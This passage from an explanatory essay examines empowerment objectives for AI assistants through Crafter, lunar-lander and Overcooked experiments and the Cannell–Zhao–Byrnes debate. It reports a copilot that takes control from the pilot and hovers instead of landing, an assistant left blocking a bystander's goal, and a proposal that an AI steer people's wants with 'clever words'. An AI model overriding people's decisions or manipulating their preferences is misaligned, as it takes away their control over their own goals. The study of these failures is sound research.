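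The potential policy uses this estimate as its reward. At each step it draws eight skills, averages their predicted scores from the current state and learns to move to states where the average is high. In a Crafter episode, the potential policy acts for the first 100 steps. The program then draws a skill at random, and the skill policy carries it out for up to 900 steps.

In Crafter, the later states given to the classifier are only about 20 steps ahead on average, and this horizon moves forward with the agent. A stock of wood that would take hundreds of steps to use therefore adds little to the score.

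### What the Crafter agents gathered and built

After a billion steps of training, the agents unlocked 7 to 8 of the 22 achievements per episode, counting both phases. The best earlier method without an external reward reached about 5.5 with the same amount of training. That method, from *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (Mohamed, Ji and colleagues, 2026), rewards an agent for reaching situations from which its future is hard to predict. An agent can thus learn to gather and craft in Crafter without any empowerment reward, although it unlocks fewer achievements.

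Agents trained on the game's own reward do far better than either. According to *Craftax* (2024), which introduced the faster version, after a billion steps they reliably unlock all the achievements except collecting a diamond and eating a plant.

The potential policy learned to collect several materials, including wood and saplings, and its estimated empowerment rose during the episode. The skills available from the states it reached included mining, crafting more tools and building. The agents also learned to avoid or kill zombies and skeletons. Ji and colleagues attribute this to the same cause that made the hungry agents eat. An agent they rewarded only for staying alive learned to survive but didn't learn the more complex crafting.

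Early in training, some agents surrounded themselves with plants and crafting tables at night, when more enemies appear. The researchers call this building a house. If the house protects the agent, the wood used to build it is an investment, like the hungry agent's meal. But the classifier identifies skills by their effect on the inventory, and a skill that uses up wood and saplings leaves an inventory that is easy to recognize. The skill policy could have learned to place tables partly for this reason, whether or not the tables kept zombies out.

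The number of achievements is also an imperfect measure of empowerment. A variant of the method that left out part of the skill reward's normalization unlocked the most achievements of any version tested, more than nine, but its scores no longer estimated a lower bound on empowerment.

### Choosing which variables count

In the Crafter experiment, an outcome is only the agent's inventory, which has 12 entries, one for each of the game's six materials and six tools. Ji and colleagues deliberately left out health, hunger and thirst. An agent with a lot of control over its health could lower it as well as raise it, and they didn't want to reward skills that make the agent worse off.

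Under this definition, eating a cow or drinking from a lake changes the score only through what it lets the agent do later, mainly by keeping it alive. The experiment therefore can't show whether an empowerment-maximizing agent would give up possessions for a meal it enjoys. Food in Crafter also comes from cows and plants, so the agent doesn't have to give up wood to get it.

Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, chose different variables for the same game. They had adults, children and artificial agents play Crafter and calculated empowerment from the records. Their outcomes include the cell in front of the player, the inventory and any rise in the player's levels of food, water, energy or health. Drinking and not drinking are therefore different outcomes for a thirsty player facing a lake, though they would be the same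 if only the inventory counted.

But counting the drink doesn't necessarily give an empowerment maximizer a reason to drink. Once the water level is full, the player can't raise it further, so drinking removes that outcome until the player is thirsty again. Recording meals had a similar effect in the purse example, except that a spent coin doesn't return by itself as thirst does.

Lidayan and colleagues found that people with higher empowerment unlocked more achievements, and that empowerment rose steadily as they played. The researchers summed empowerment over all the situations a player had encountered, so the total grows as the player learns what different actions do. This total doesn't measure what the player could do at each moment, so it can't show whether using up an item reduced the player's later options.

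If the measured outcome leaves out materials, an agent can use them up without directly reducing its empowerment. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) simulated a world of earth blocks and counted only the places an agent could reach within 15 steps. The agent could carry one block at a time and place or destroy it. A flying agent dug into the ground and destroyed the blocks, since they were only in its way. An agent that could climb one block at a time used blocks to build staircases. When a stream of lava divided the world, the climbing agent usually bridged it with a block and walked across.

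A third agent could neither fly nor climb, and it usually stayed where it was. If it dug a hole and dropped in, it couldn't get out. Its score included all the places it could reach by digging, so the score stayed high even though the agent never used that option. Leaving materials out of the outcome had removed the bias against using up blocks, but not the bias against irreversible moves.

The choice of variables also changed what Ji and colleagues' agents did in a simulated arena with a four-legged robot and a ball. When the outcome covered all 42 features of the scene, the potential policy moved the robot to the middle of the arena, where it could go in any direction. When the outcome covered only the ball's position, the policy moved the robot to the ball, and the skills made it kick the ball in different directions.

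### Accruing and spending empowerment

Ji and colleagues describe the potential policy as accruing empowerment and the skills as spending it. The skills can spend empowerment without using up any resource, although the wording suggests an agent that saves first and enjoys its savings later. For example, when the robot walks from the middle of the arena to a wall, its empowerment score falls, even though it has used nothing up and could walk back.

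Materials do get used up in Crafter, and both policies spend them. In one illustrated episode, the potential policy collected wood, built a table and made a wooden sword before the switch. By the requirements in *CrafterDojo*, this took three pieces of wood. Skills started from that point then made a pickaxe, built a furnace and planted a sapling, among other things. The policy meant to maximize potential empowerment thus spends materials without an explicit instruction to do so, which fits the calculation for the table.

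The potential policy gets no reward for leaving a state with high empowerment to pursue something else. In the arena it goes to the middle and stays there, and in a task with a robot arm and three blocks it moves next to the blocks and stays there. The skills then move the robot or the blocks because they are rewarded separately for producing outcomes that the classifier can tell apart. The program sets when to switch from the potential policy to a skill, and it picks the skill at random. In Crafter the switch comes after only 100 steps, which is too early to tell whether the potential policy would keep gathering or when it would stop.

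Nobody in these experiments asks for anything, so a randomly chosen skill is as good as any other. If an assistant took over the potential policy's role for a person, the person would have to do the spending and would want particular things. *The Geometry of Empowerment*, by Ji and colleagues, examines how well a state with high empowerment prepares an agent for a goal it learns only later. They prove that, in worlds with a finite number of states, such a state guarantees some ability to adapt if the possible rewards are spread evenly in every direction, but may offer no such advantage if some kinds of reward are much more likely than others. People's wants, like those of the cold person at the woodpile, are much closer to the uneven case.

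## Trained assistants: a lunar lander that hovers and a shared kitchen

Many tasks that people want help with end by using something up. A pilot gives up height to land, and a cook empties the pot to serve soup. Researchers have trained assistants to increase another agent's influence in a landing game and a cooking game. In the landing game, a copilot whose reward gave too much weight to options kept the lander in the air. In the cooking game, the assistant helped a simulated cook serve more soup, but the kitchen never ran out of ingredients.

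### How the copilot's bonus works

Du and colleagues trained their assistants on an ordinary reward plus c times the person's empowerment, the same sum as in the woodpile warmth example. They began with a grid world in which heavy blocks trap a simulated person. The program could estimate empowerment almost directly in this world by simulating 1,000 random runs and taking the logarithm of the number of different end states.

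When four blocks surrounded the person in the middle of the grid, this assistant got them to their goal in all of 100 trials, in 4.8 steps on average. An assistant that tried to infer the goal, with every cell as a candidate, succeeded in 50% of trials, because it sometimes pushed a block onto the goal. With two candidates, one of them correct, it succeeded every time and needed 2.6 steps. Empowerment therefore worked better only when the assistant had a poor idea of what the person might want.

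The main experiment used Lunar Lander, a game in which a player fires a main thruster and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Positions in this game vary continuously, so the program can't count separate end states. Instead, it simulates ten random runs from the lander's current state and calculates the variance of the final positions, which measures how spread out they are.

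This variance is only a rough substitute for empowerment. If five runs end three meters to the left and five end three meters to the right, the variance is 9, but there are only two outcomes, or 1 bit. If ten runs end evenly spaced over the same stretch, the variance is about 3.7, but there are ten outcomes, or 3.32 bits. Variance also increases when outcomes differ by chance. A conference reviewer gave Du and colleagues the example of a wheelchair that uses variance to empower its occupant. It might choose jaywalking over a pedestrian crossing because the outcomes of jaywalking vary more. The researchers acknowledge that their method assumes equal noise in every state.

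The copilot receives the lander's position, speed and tilt and the pilot's last 20 inputs, but not the location of the flags. It replaces an input only if it estimates that another action would be better by more than a set margin. Its ordinary reward depends on landing at the right site. The reviewer pointed out that this reward, combined with the record of inputs, encourages the copilot to infer where the pilot is heading. The design therefore already mixes empowerment with some inference of the pilot's goal.

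### What the bonus did for pilots

The researchers first trained copilots with flawed simulated pilots, trying values of c from 0.00001 to 10. A value of 0.001 gave the best results. The table shows the percentage of successful landings over 100 test games, averaged over ten repetitions.

| Simulated pilot | No copilot | Copilot without the bonus | Copilot with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | 5.9 | 9.7 |
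| Repeats its last action 85% of the time | 11.9 | 38.4 | 37.3 |
| Takes a wrong action 30% of the time | 11.6 | 8.5 | 30.7 |
| Steers sideways but never fires the main thruster | 0 | 2.8 | 10.8 |

Twenty people then each played 25 practice rounds, followed by 50 rounds with each copilot. The order of the copilots varied between participants, and nobody told them how the copilots differed. They landed successfully in 33% of rounds with the bonus and 17% without it. The copilot with the bonus slowed and steadied the lander, which gave people more time to steer.

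On a seven-point scale, participants rated this copilot 6.4 for making parts of the task easier, compared with 5.55 for the other one. They also felt somewhat more in control of the lander (4.7 against 3.6), but the difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of questions. Some participants said the added stability came with less control over the side thrusters.

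At a small weight, the bonus helped people finish a task that ends their options. But when c was too large, Du and colleagues found that the copilot usually took control from the pilot and just hovered. They list this as a limitation of the method, since an assistant that weights stability too heavily can prevent landing altogether. They don't report the value of c at which hovering began or how many landings it prevented.

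The hovering result appears in the final version of the paper but not in the first, which Du and colleagues posted in 2020 before the conference reviews. The reviewer who raised the wheelchair example also asked whether the bonus rewards the copilot for preventing a landing, since the simulated runs end closer together as the lander nears its target.

### What a landing uses up

Descending lowers the score because it leaves the lander fewer places to land. Suppose a simplified lander falls one meter per step, and at each step can also move one meter left, one meter right, or neither. From a height of ten meters it can land in 21 places, which is 4.39 bits. From three meters it can land in seven, or 2.81 bits, and on the ground it has only one place left, or 0 bits. Height provides options, as the coins in the purse do, but the pilot has to use up all of it to land.

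Landing also ends the round once the lander comes to rest, so the copilot collects no further bonus. While the lander hovers, the copilot collects the bonus at every step, and waiting doesn't reduce it because the horizon rolls forward with each step.

The value of c above which hovering earns more than landing depends on how many steps are left in the game. Suppose that landing earns 200 points more than running out of time, that the variance averages 10 while the lander is in the air, and that later rewards count as much as earlier ones. With 1,000 steps left, the copilot can collect 10,000 × c by hovering, so hovering earns more if c is above 0.02. With 100 steps left, c has to be above 0.2. These figures are invented, but the pattern holds whenever the copilot receives the bonus at every step and the landing reward only once. As with the bonus for warmth, one fixed weight doesn't suit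 every situation.

### A bad setting or a bad target

The hovering copilot came up as evidence in a public exchange about whether an AI should maximize human empowerment. Jacob Cannell had argued that empowerment covers most of what such an AI needs, because it stands in for people's long-term interests. Stephen Zhao disagreed. He had considered a research project on human empowerment but dropped it, partly because of the problem the hovering copilot illustrates.

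Zhao objected that people sometimes want to commit to a decision and accept its consequences, even when that leaves them with less power. His examples include tourists on a deep-sea submarine trip and protesters who let others tie them to a tree. He saw the same conflict in the lander result. The pilot wants to land, but landing reduces the pilot's options, so an assistant that gives enough weight to options prevents it. In his view, this makes human empowerment unsafe to maximize, however carefully the designer sets c.

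Cannell replied that the copilot did help at some settings, and that nearly every machine-learning system fails at others. He also thought the game was too short to reveal much. Hovering maximizes empowerment only for an assistant that looks a short way ahead. If the lander had limited fuel, running out would mean a fatal crash, but a crew that landed safely could live and work for years. The plan that maximizes empowerment would then include a safe landing.

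Cannell is right about the settings, since people landed about twice as often with c at 0.001. However, in this game only the ordinary reward encouraged the copilot to land, and raising c brings its behavior closer to what the bonus alone would produce. The researchers also chose c by checking which value led to the most landings. They could do this because they knew that the pilots wanted to land, but an assistant based on empowerment is supposed to work without that kind of knowledge.

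A longer time limit alone would make hovering more attractive, because the copilot could collect the bonus for longer. Cannell's argument about length works because the scenario also includes limited fuel and a life after landing. Suppose the crew has 5 bits of empowerment per step in the air, 2 bits per step on the ground and none after a crash, with fuel for 100 steps of hovering. The table shows their total empowerment over 1,000 steps, ignoring the time it takes to descend.

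| Plan | Total empowerment |
|---|---|
| Hover until the fuel runs out, then crash | 500 bits |
| Land immediately | 2,000 bits |
| Hover for 99 steps, then land | 2,297 bits |

A far-sighted assistant lands, as Cannell expects, but it waits until the fuel is almost gone, because each step in the air adds 3 bits. It would land immediately only if saving the fuel for one step of hovering would later give the crew more than 3 bits. In that case, landing would be an investment, like the hungry agents' meals. The protester at the tree is a harder case for Cannell, because being tied up may not lead to greater power later, even over a long life.

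Some of the copilot's behavior may come from the substitute measure rather than from empowerment. The simulated runs pick the lander's actions at random, so the score measures what the lander can do, whether or not the pilot can make it do so. A copilot therefore isn't penalized for ignoring the pilot completely. If the calculation included the copilot's real behavior, a pilot who is completely ignored would have 0 bits of empowerment, like the owner of a woodpile that stays locked. But if the copilot obeyed every sideways command and refused only to descend, the pilot would still have many positions to choose from at every step, so even the corrected score could favor staying in the air.

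### Scoring the influence a person actually has

The assistants in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* maximize effective empowerment, which depends on what the person really does. At each step, the program compares the person's current action, A, with a state S₊ drawn from a random time in the future, with later times less likely. The assistant tries to maximize

E = the expected sum over t of γᵗ × I(Aₜ; S₊ | sₜ),

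where γ is the discount factor, which also sets how far ahead S₊ tends to be. At 0.9, it is about ten steps away on average.

Calculating this exactly would require knowing how the person behaves in every state. The researchers instead train neural networks to produce three summaries, each a list of numbers. The first describes the current state and both agents' actions, the second leaves out the person's action, and the third describes a possible future state. Training makes a summary of the present match the futures that followed it more closely than futures taken from other moments. Summaries that predict which states will follow are called successor representations.

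The difference between the two matches estimates how much the person's action changed the chance of a particular future. Apart from a constant, the assistant's reward at each step is

log₂ [ P(S₊ | state, both actions) / P(S₊ | state, assistant's action) ].

Suppose onion soup appears later in 80% of cases when the cook has just picked up an onion, but in only 40% of cases overall. If the cook picks up an onion and onion soup later appears, the ratio is 80/40 = 2, and the assistant receives a reward of log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

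### What the theorem guarantees

The woodpile example touched on the researchers' proof that effective empowerment gives a lower bound on people's average reward. For γ close enough to 1, the bound is

√E ≤ (β/e) × J, or equivalently J ≥ (e/β) × √E.

J is the person's average reward across all the goals they might have, and e is the constant, about 2.718. The person chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × the action's value), so β measures how reliably they pick good actions. When β is 0, they choose at random.

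For a fixed E, doubling β halves the reward that the theorem guarantees. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the people who choose best, though they may well get more than the guaranteed reward. The theorem also assumes that people judge each action correctly given what the assistant will do. Someone who hasn't noticed that the copilot refuses to land wouldn't meet this condition.

The researchers assume that every way of valuing the states is equally likely. In a kitchen, this gives an onion lying in a corner the same weight as a bowl of soup on the counter. They say the argument can work for other distributions of goals, but the assistant's objective would then need a correction that favors the states people are more likely to want. To make that correction, a designer would have to know something about people's goals.

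For spending, the most important assumption is that people can reach every state given unlimited time. This holds in a world that restarts from a random state, as long as every state is a possible starting point. The proof relies on it for the claim that the very distant future doesn't depend on the current state or on any single action. An action can then carry information about that future only because it is evidence of the person's goal, which also affects which states they will spend time in. In such a world, the ingredients used in a meal eventually come back, so the theorem can't show whether effective empowerment correctly handles permanent spending.

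The guarantee applies as γ approaches 1, but the standard assistant in the experiments used a γ of 0.9, so they have to be judged on their own results.

### Blocks, onions and soup

The researchers first returned to the grid world with heavy blocks. With two blocks, their method learned more slowly than Du and colleagues' method but eventually did about as well. With five, seven or ten blocks, it did much better, and the older method did worse than an assistant that moved at random. An assistant that picked the most empowering action at each step, without considering later rewards, did far worse than the standard one.

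The next experiment used Overcooked, a cooperative game in which players put ingredients in pots, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it for points. A program trained to imitate recorded human play acted as the cook, and the assistant moved ingredients and dishes around the kitchen. The table shows the average reward in three kitchens. "Reward inference" is an assistant that tries to learn the cook's reward from the cook's behavior.

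| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | Method of Du and colleagues | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The assistant trained on effective empowerment did best in all three, so it didn't stop the cook from serving soup. It beat a random assistant by much less than it beat the older method. In the cramped room, the older method did far worse than the random assistant. No real people took part in these tests.

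In one recorded episode in the ring-shaped kitchen, the assistant waits for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then adds another to the same pot, although a second pot is already nearly full. The researchers explain that the assistant follows the cook's lead to increase the effect of the cook's actions. An assistant aiming only to finish the next soup might have topped up the fuller pot. This single episode doesn't show that the assistant generally avoided finishing a soup.

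### If the pantry could run out

In the standard version of Overcooked, dispensers supply unlimited onions and dishes. Serving a soup empties a pot that the players can refill and frees the cook to start something new, so even an assistant biased against using things up would have little reason to delay serving.

An invented example with a pantry separates the effect of the measure from the effect of the endless supply. A person cooks soup on four evenings, picking at random from the ingredients they have. The pantry starts with four ingredients, each enough for one soup. If an assistant locks the pantry, the person either waits or plays one of four board games, also picked at random. Later states show what they picked, and the table gives the sum of effective empowerment over the four evenings, without discounting.

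| Supply | Pantry open | Pantry locked, person waits | Pantry locked, person plays games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restocked every morning | 8 bits | 0 bits | 8 bits |
| Never restocked | 4.58 bits | 0 bits | 8 bits |

If the person would do nothing but wait, the assistant leaves the pantry open, even when nobody restocks it. The assistant gets no reward for a full pantry that nobody uses, so it lacks the reason to hoard that potential empowerment created in the woodpile example.

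If the person would play games instead of making soup, the result depends on whether the pantry is restocked. With restocking, soup and games score the same, which hides the loss from spending. Without it, the loss returns because each soup leaves fewer ingredients to choose from the next evening, while the games stay on the shelf. The assistant therefore locks the pantry.

Restocking helps less if the person has settled tastes. Like the person who burns a log every evening, someone who always makes onion soup transmits 0 bits, so the assistant prefers the games even with a full pantry. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove more generally that a person who pursues a goal without any randomness transmits only information about which goal it is, at most log₂ N bits for N possible goals. Once someone has chosen one of four soups, the chopping, cooking and serving can transmit at most 2 bits in total.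 Serving the soup may be what they care about most, but it adds no bits if the earlier steps have already revealed their choice.

### Assistants trained since 2025

The lander and kitchen assistants are now mainly of historical interest because each was a small network trained for one game. Later work has extended the approach to language models and to spaces that several people share, but it hasn't recreated the conflict between keeping options open and finishing the task.

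The coding assistant in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* learns to suggest the longest stretch of a program to which a language model assigns a high enough probability, at least 80% in the simulated tests. The method is based on effective empowerment with γ set to 0, so it doesn't plan for the choices that remain after the program is done. Finishing is also the programmer's own action, and the assistant can't block it.

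The researchers tested this assistant on 554 competitive programming problems, with a language model in the programmer's place. With one assistant model, the share of problems solved on the first attempt was more than double that of the best alternative. They also calculated a score that falls as the programmer's effort rises. A correct program scores 0.999 raised to the power of (0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written), where a token is a short piece of text. Reading 300 tokens and writing 200 lowers a correct program's score from 1 to 0.88. The assistant also did better than the alternatives on this score, so it wasn't prolonging the work to preserve the programmer's choices.

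In a study with 18 people, 78% said they would enjoy using this assistant more than the alternative. They accepted 8.08% of its suggestions, compared with 6.18% of the alternative's, and deleted less of the text they had accepted. These results don't measure how many people finished their programs.

Yang and colleagues did reward simulated people for reaching goals, but each goal reappeared somewhere else as soon as its owner reached it, so success never ended the task. The assistant also looked only three steps ahead. It could still harm bystanders, however. When it could push boxes but not pull them, it sometimes ended up standing on a bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. In a preliminary test, they trained an assistant to maximize the sum of both people's effective empowerment. This often gave the bystander more influence, but the assistant's own user earned significantly less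 reward.

None of these studies compares a supply that refills with one that runs out under the same assistant objective. They also don't report how often people finish a task as the weight on empowerment rises. Replacing the kitchen's onion dispensers with a fixed crate of onions would be a simple test, particularly if the cook had something else to do that used nothing up.

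## The hundred-dollar meal: a dispute over whether the bias matters

Cannell and Zhao mainly disagreed over how much it matters if an AI that maximizes empowerment discourages spending. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), Cannell proposed human empowerment as the main objective for a highly capable AI. In the comments, he conceded that an AI with only this objective would always choose a person's future options over a hundred-dollar meal. He still thought the objective was nearly sufficient and gave several reasons for treating the meal as a minor exception.

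### Why long-term aims might converge

Cannell thinks evolution gave people motives that are useful whatever happens later, such as gaining knowledge, status and wealth, because a 20-watt brain can't plan in any detail from birth to reproduction. He estimates that people reproduce about 10¹¹ "neural clock cycles" after birth, counting 100 cycles per second for 32 years.

Cannell makes the same argument about people's conscious goals. Someone who wants to cure a disease and someone who wants to sail around the world both need health, money and allies. Researchers call it instrumental convergence when very different final goals call for the same intermediate steps. An AI could help with those steps without knowing the person's goal. He adds that people's values drift, so errors in a model of those values grow the further ahead the AI plans.

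In the comments he put the claim as a formula. Let V(wₜ) be the value a person gives to the state of the world at time t, P(wₜ) their power in that state, and β a discount factor. Then, for a wide class of values, as β approaches 1,

best plan for Σ βᵗ P(wₜ) ≈ best plan for Σ βᵗ V(wₜ).

Cannell attributes this to existing theorems about convergence and doesn't prove it in the thread. It fails for some very patient people. Suppose someone has ten coins to spend on meals over ten days and values each day's meals at the square root of the number eaten, so a second meal on the same day adds less than the first. With β at 1, every day counts equally. The best plan is one meal a day, for a total value of 10, whereas eating all ten meals on one day gives 3.16. But an assistant that scores the purse over a rolling horizon of ten days would prefer this person to buy no meals.

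Agents with different goals may well all want to earn the coins, but they would use them differently. Cannell partly allows for this in his essay, since he expects the plans of different agents to look similar at first and diverge later.

### Where to put the cutoff

Two other commenters, Charlie Steiner and Steven Byrnes, objected that the AI would want people to accumulate resources and never spend them. Cannell agreed that long-term planning favors saving and investing over spending. In his reply to Zhao, he limited his claim to the long-term part of what people value, beyond "some reasonable future time cutoff." He said this was why the title includes "almost."

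Zhao doubted that anyone could choose a good cutoff. The AI is short-sighted if the cutoff is too short, and if it is too long, the AI never lets people spend their money and always gets them to hoard more. A hard-coded cutoff also causes trouble for anything that happens close to it, and Zhao thought an adaptive cutoff would be hard to build.

The purse example supports his first two points, since a short horizon ignored waste and a long one counted every meal as a loss. A loan can illustrate the third. If the AI always looks exactly one year ahead, it counts a $1,000 loan due in 13 months as pure gain and recommends it, because the repayment is beyond the cutoff. A month later the repayment is within the cutoff, and the AI counts the same debt as a loss.

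Cannell suggested discounting future options at the person's own rate instead of ignoring everything after a certain date. This would remove the sudden change in the loan example, but it wouldn't give the AI a reason to buy the meal. Heavier discounting reduces the weight of the lost options but still gives no weight to the pleasure of eating, so at best the AI becomes indifferent to the meal. Cannell also warned that too much of this tuning would undo the convergence his argument depends on.

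In a later exchange, Byrnes pointed out that an AI with a rolling horizon, which always wants people to be empowered later, never wants them to use their power now. Cannell responded that an AI could instead maximize people's empowerment at a fixed date, such as 2048, and then it wouldn't care how they spent it in 2049. Byrnes agreed that a stable goal of this kind would avoid the problem. But until 2048, the AI would still have a reason to discourage any meal that left people with fewer options on that date.

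### Death, patience and free meals

Cannell also told Zhao that death limits how far ahead an AI has to look. But a lifetime is long enough for a hundred dollars to matter. Under the fixed-deadline rule from the purse example, someone who has 40 years to live, earns nothing and makes one purchase a day would need about 14,600 coins before the assistant became indifferent to their meals.

Other parts of his proposal remove this limit. He suggests the AI could empower humanity as a whole, which doesn't end when one person dies. He also expects a successful AI to overcome death by running people's minds on computers ("uploading").

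Cannell expects these longer-lived people to discount the future less, which would bring their wishes closer to what the AI wants for them. Greater patience can favor saving. Suppose a person can spend $100 on a meal now or invest it at 5% a year, and enjoys a meal in proportion to its price. After 30 years they would have $432. If they discount each year by 6%, that later meal is worth only about $68 to them today, so they eat now. If they discount by 3%, it is worth about $173, so they wait. However, they face the same choice again every year, so if they never die, they keep putting off the meal forever. The person and the AI then agree, but only because the person now plans to save forever.

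Cannell also argues that these people could have almost any pleasure at any time for free. If meals cost nothing, eating one uses up no money and the conflict disappears. That would make the bias harmless for people with such abundance, but the argument doesn't apply to anyone who still has to pay for meals.

### Dinner with friends and dinner alone

The reply that applies most directly to people today is that most spending only converts one kind of empowerment into another. According to Cannell, money spent on an evening with friends mostly turns financial power into social power. He says the same of Zhao's submarine trip, which gives the tourist knowledge and a good story. He accepts that eating an expensive meal alone at home does sacrifice future options for pleasure.

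The purse example can show how far this reply holds. A person has ten coins, three kinds of goods to buy and unlimited time. Dinner with new friends costs one coin, and the friends will later do the person one favor, such as helping them move house. A meal alone also costs one coin but brings no favor. The outcome records what is on the shelf and whether the person has had the favor. The table gives the number of outcomes the person can still reach after each choice.

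| Tonight's choice | The friends can also meet another night | The friends can meet only tonight |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the coin | 506 | 286 |
| Dinner with friends | 440 | 440 |
| Meal alone | 385 | 220 |

If the friends can meet only tonight, Cannell is right about the dinner. Dinner with them raises the count from 286 to 440, a gain of 0.62 bits, whereas the meal alone loses 0.38 bits. If the friends can also meet another night, the assistant postpones the dinner for as long as the invitation stands, just as the maximizer with unlimited time never bought the knitting needles.

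Even when the first dinner raises the count by converting money into a favor, the next may not. If the friends have already promised their favor and a second dinner adds nothing to it, the count falls from 440 to 330. By this measure, buying dinner for old friends who would help anyway is a poor use of money. The assistant would also look for the cheapest way to make friends. If a free walk in the park earned the same favor as the dinner, the person would keep all ten coins and could reach 572 outcomes.

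A coin is worth more bits to someone who has few coins, so a poor person's friends must be more useful than a rich person's before the assistant will approve of an evening out with them.

Some spending that looks like consumption therefore counts as conversion, but on this account the evening has value only for what the person can do afterwards. The submarine trip would count for just as much if the tourist were miserable throughout, as long as the story was equally good.

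### Fun as an end in itself

Cannell's essay says that the human drives for status, curiosity and even fun all derive from empowerment. Byrnes thought this could mean two things. People might be born wanting empowerment and then learn that fun helps them get it. Or they might be born wanting fun, because that wish tended to give their ancestors more power and so more descendants.

Byrnes accepted the second account but strongly rejected the first, because people and animals do things for fun long before they could know that it will be useful. If the second account is right, people want fun as an end in itself, so an AI that maximizes their empowerment would pursue different things for them than they want for themselves. Cannell replied that he mostly meant the second account.

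That answer weakens his case, because the reason a desire evolved doesn't determine what satisfies it. A taste for rich food may have helped people's ancestors survive, but a diner who wants a good meal wouldn't accept a pill with the same nutrients.

Byrnes also worried that the AI would try to change what people want. It could spend Monday gathering resources and hand them over on Tuesday, which would be good. But it could also spend Monday brainwashing someone to be hungrier for power, which might likewise leave that person with more resources for the rest of their life. Byrnes didn't see how the formula could distinguish the two cases. Cannell answered that an AI more capable than people would do better to create the wealth itself.

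But the AI could do both, since talking someone out of their taste for restaurants takes little effort and saves money every time they stay home. Cannell's essay describes using "clever words" to steer people towards greater empowerment as an easy gain. He expects such changes to be mostly in people's long-term interest, and he thinks moderate fun may survive because much of it seems related to empowerment. That reason doesn't cover a meal eaten alone, which he had accepted as a case where fun and empowerment conflict.

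### Adding a goal to the score

For such cases, Cannell proposed a mixed objective in which the AI would learn people's short-term wants and use empowerment for the long term. He thought short-term wants would be much easier to model, so empowerment would still cover most of what is hard to model.

Catenacci Volpi and Polani, in *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, developed a precise way to combine a goal with keeping options open. Their version of empowerment allows only mixtures of action sequences that do well enough at a given goal:

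max over p(a) of I(A; Sₙ | s), subject to E[Q(s, A)] ≥ q.

Q(s, A) is the agent's expected total reward if it carries out the sequence A from state s and then behaves as well as possible. The designer sets q, the lowest acceptable average.

Suppose a person can spend an evening in four ways, each with a different outcome. The dinner they want is worth 4 points and the others are worth 0. With no minimum average, the best mixture picks each option equally often and gives 2 bits, but it averages only 1 point. If the minimum, q, is 3, the mixture must pick the dinner at least three-quarters of the time, and the measure falls to 1.21 bits. If q is 4, only the dinner is allowed and the measure is 0 bits. The measure thus gives the number of bits that remain when a person pursues a goal to a chosen standard.

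To calculate this, the researchers replace the minimum with a weight, µ, on the expected reward. The result is ordinary empowerment when µ is 0. With a large enough µ, the agent simply pursues its goal as well as it can. They also use µ to choose the agent's moves by adding the immediate reward to a weighted combination of expected reward and information from the next state.

### What the goal-directed agents did

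Catenacci Volpi and Polani tested the method in grid worlds where the agent loses one point for every step until it reaches its goal. In one grid, the shortest route ran through a narrow tunnel, where the agent had few options. With µ, the weight on the goal, set to 0.03, an agent looking four steps ahead stopped at the tunnel's entrance. At 0.04 it stopped one cell inside, and at 0.17 it reached the goal. The lunar lander similarly stayed in the air when empowerment had too much weight.

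The right weight depends on the situation. In a different grid, an agent with µ at 0.03 and a three-step look-ahead did reach its goal, by a longer route around a tunnel. The researchers used this grid to test whether keeping options open helps when the goal changes. After five to eight steps, they moved the goal to a random cell and compared this agent with one that had taken the shortest route. Over 10,000 runs, the agent that kept more options open did no worse after the change and perhaps slightly better. But they counted rewards only from the moment the goal moved, so the comparison leaves out any reward lost by taking the longer route before then.

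In another experiment, the agent could reach one goal through cells with an extra penalty, or a second goal through cells where it often slipped sideways. With µ at 10.2, it risked slipping, as an agent that cared only about reward would. With µ at 6.7, it accepted the penalty to keep more control over its movements. At both settings, it first followed a path that kept both goals within easy reach, and turned towards one only when it had to choose.

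This delayed commitment is more useful than never committing. A diner who behaved this way would study the menu until the kitchen was about to close and then order. But the diner orders only if µ is high enough, and with a low µ might stay outside the restaurant, like the agent at the tunnel.

### What the assistant has to learn

Catenacci Volpi and Polani gave the agents in these experiments their goals, specifying the reward in every state and how the world responds to each action. They calculated the best possible behavior for each goal, then the agent's empowerment. When the goal moved, they gave the agent a new policy. The method can use a less accurate estimate of Q, which measures how well each action serves the goal, but it needs some estimate.

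These agents also acted for themselves. An assistant that used the same method for a person would have to learn what that person wants, either by asking them or from their behavior. This may be easy for a meal, since people can usually say whether they want dinner. With Cannell's division of labor, an AI could therefore avoid having to predict what someone will want decades from now, which is an advantage over learning all their goals.

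The assistant would also need to know how much the meal matters to the person compared with the options it uses up. The weight µ sets this balance, and in the grid worlds a weight that works in one place can fail in another. Two people with the same income and appetite may reasonably disagree about whether to eat out or save for a house. To choose the right weight for each, the assistant has to learn about their long-term plans as well as what they want tonight.

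Some consumption is itself a long-term goal. A person might save for twenty years to sail around the world and have little money left at the end. An assistant that maximizes empowerment would help them save during those years. On the day they buy the boat, it would support the purchase only if its model of their short-term wants gave those wants more weight than the loss of everything they had saved. To judge this correctly, the assistant would have to know that they had been saving for the voyage, and Cannell hoped that an AI would not need to learn long-term goals of this kind.

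## Measuring power by the goals a person could attain

An assistant can take goals into account without learning which one a person has. For each goal the person might have, it can estimate how likely they would be to attain it if they tried. Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham build a measure of power this way in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (August 2026). Their measure lowers the score of an assistant that never does what people ask. But buying a meal still usually lowers the score, because being able to attain a goal counts for almost as much as having attained it.

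### From single goals to a score in bits

A goal, g, is a set of states in which the person would have what they want. The goal-attainment capability C(s, g) is 1 if state s already satisfies the goal. Otherwise it is

C(s, g) = γ × E[C(s′, g)],

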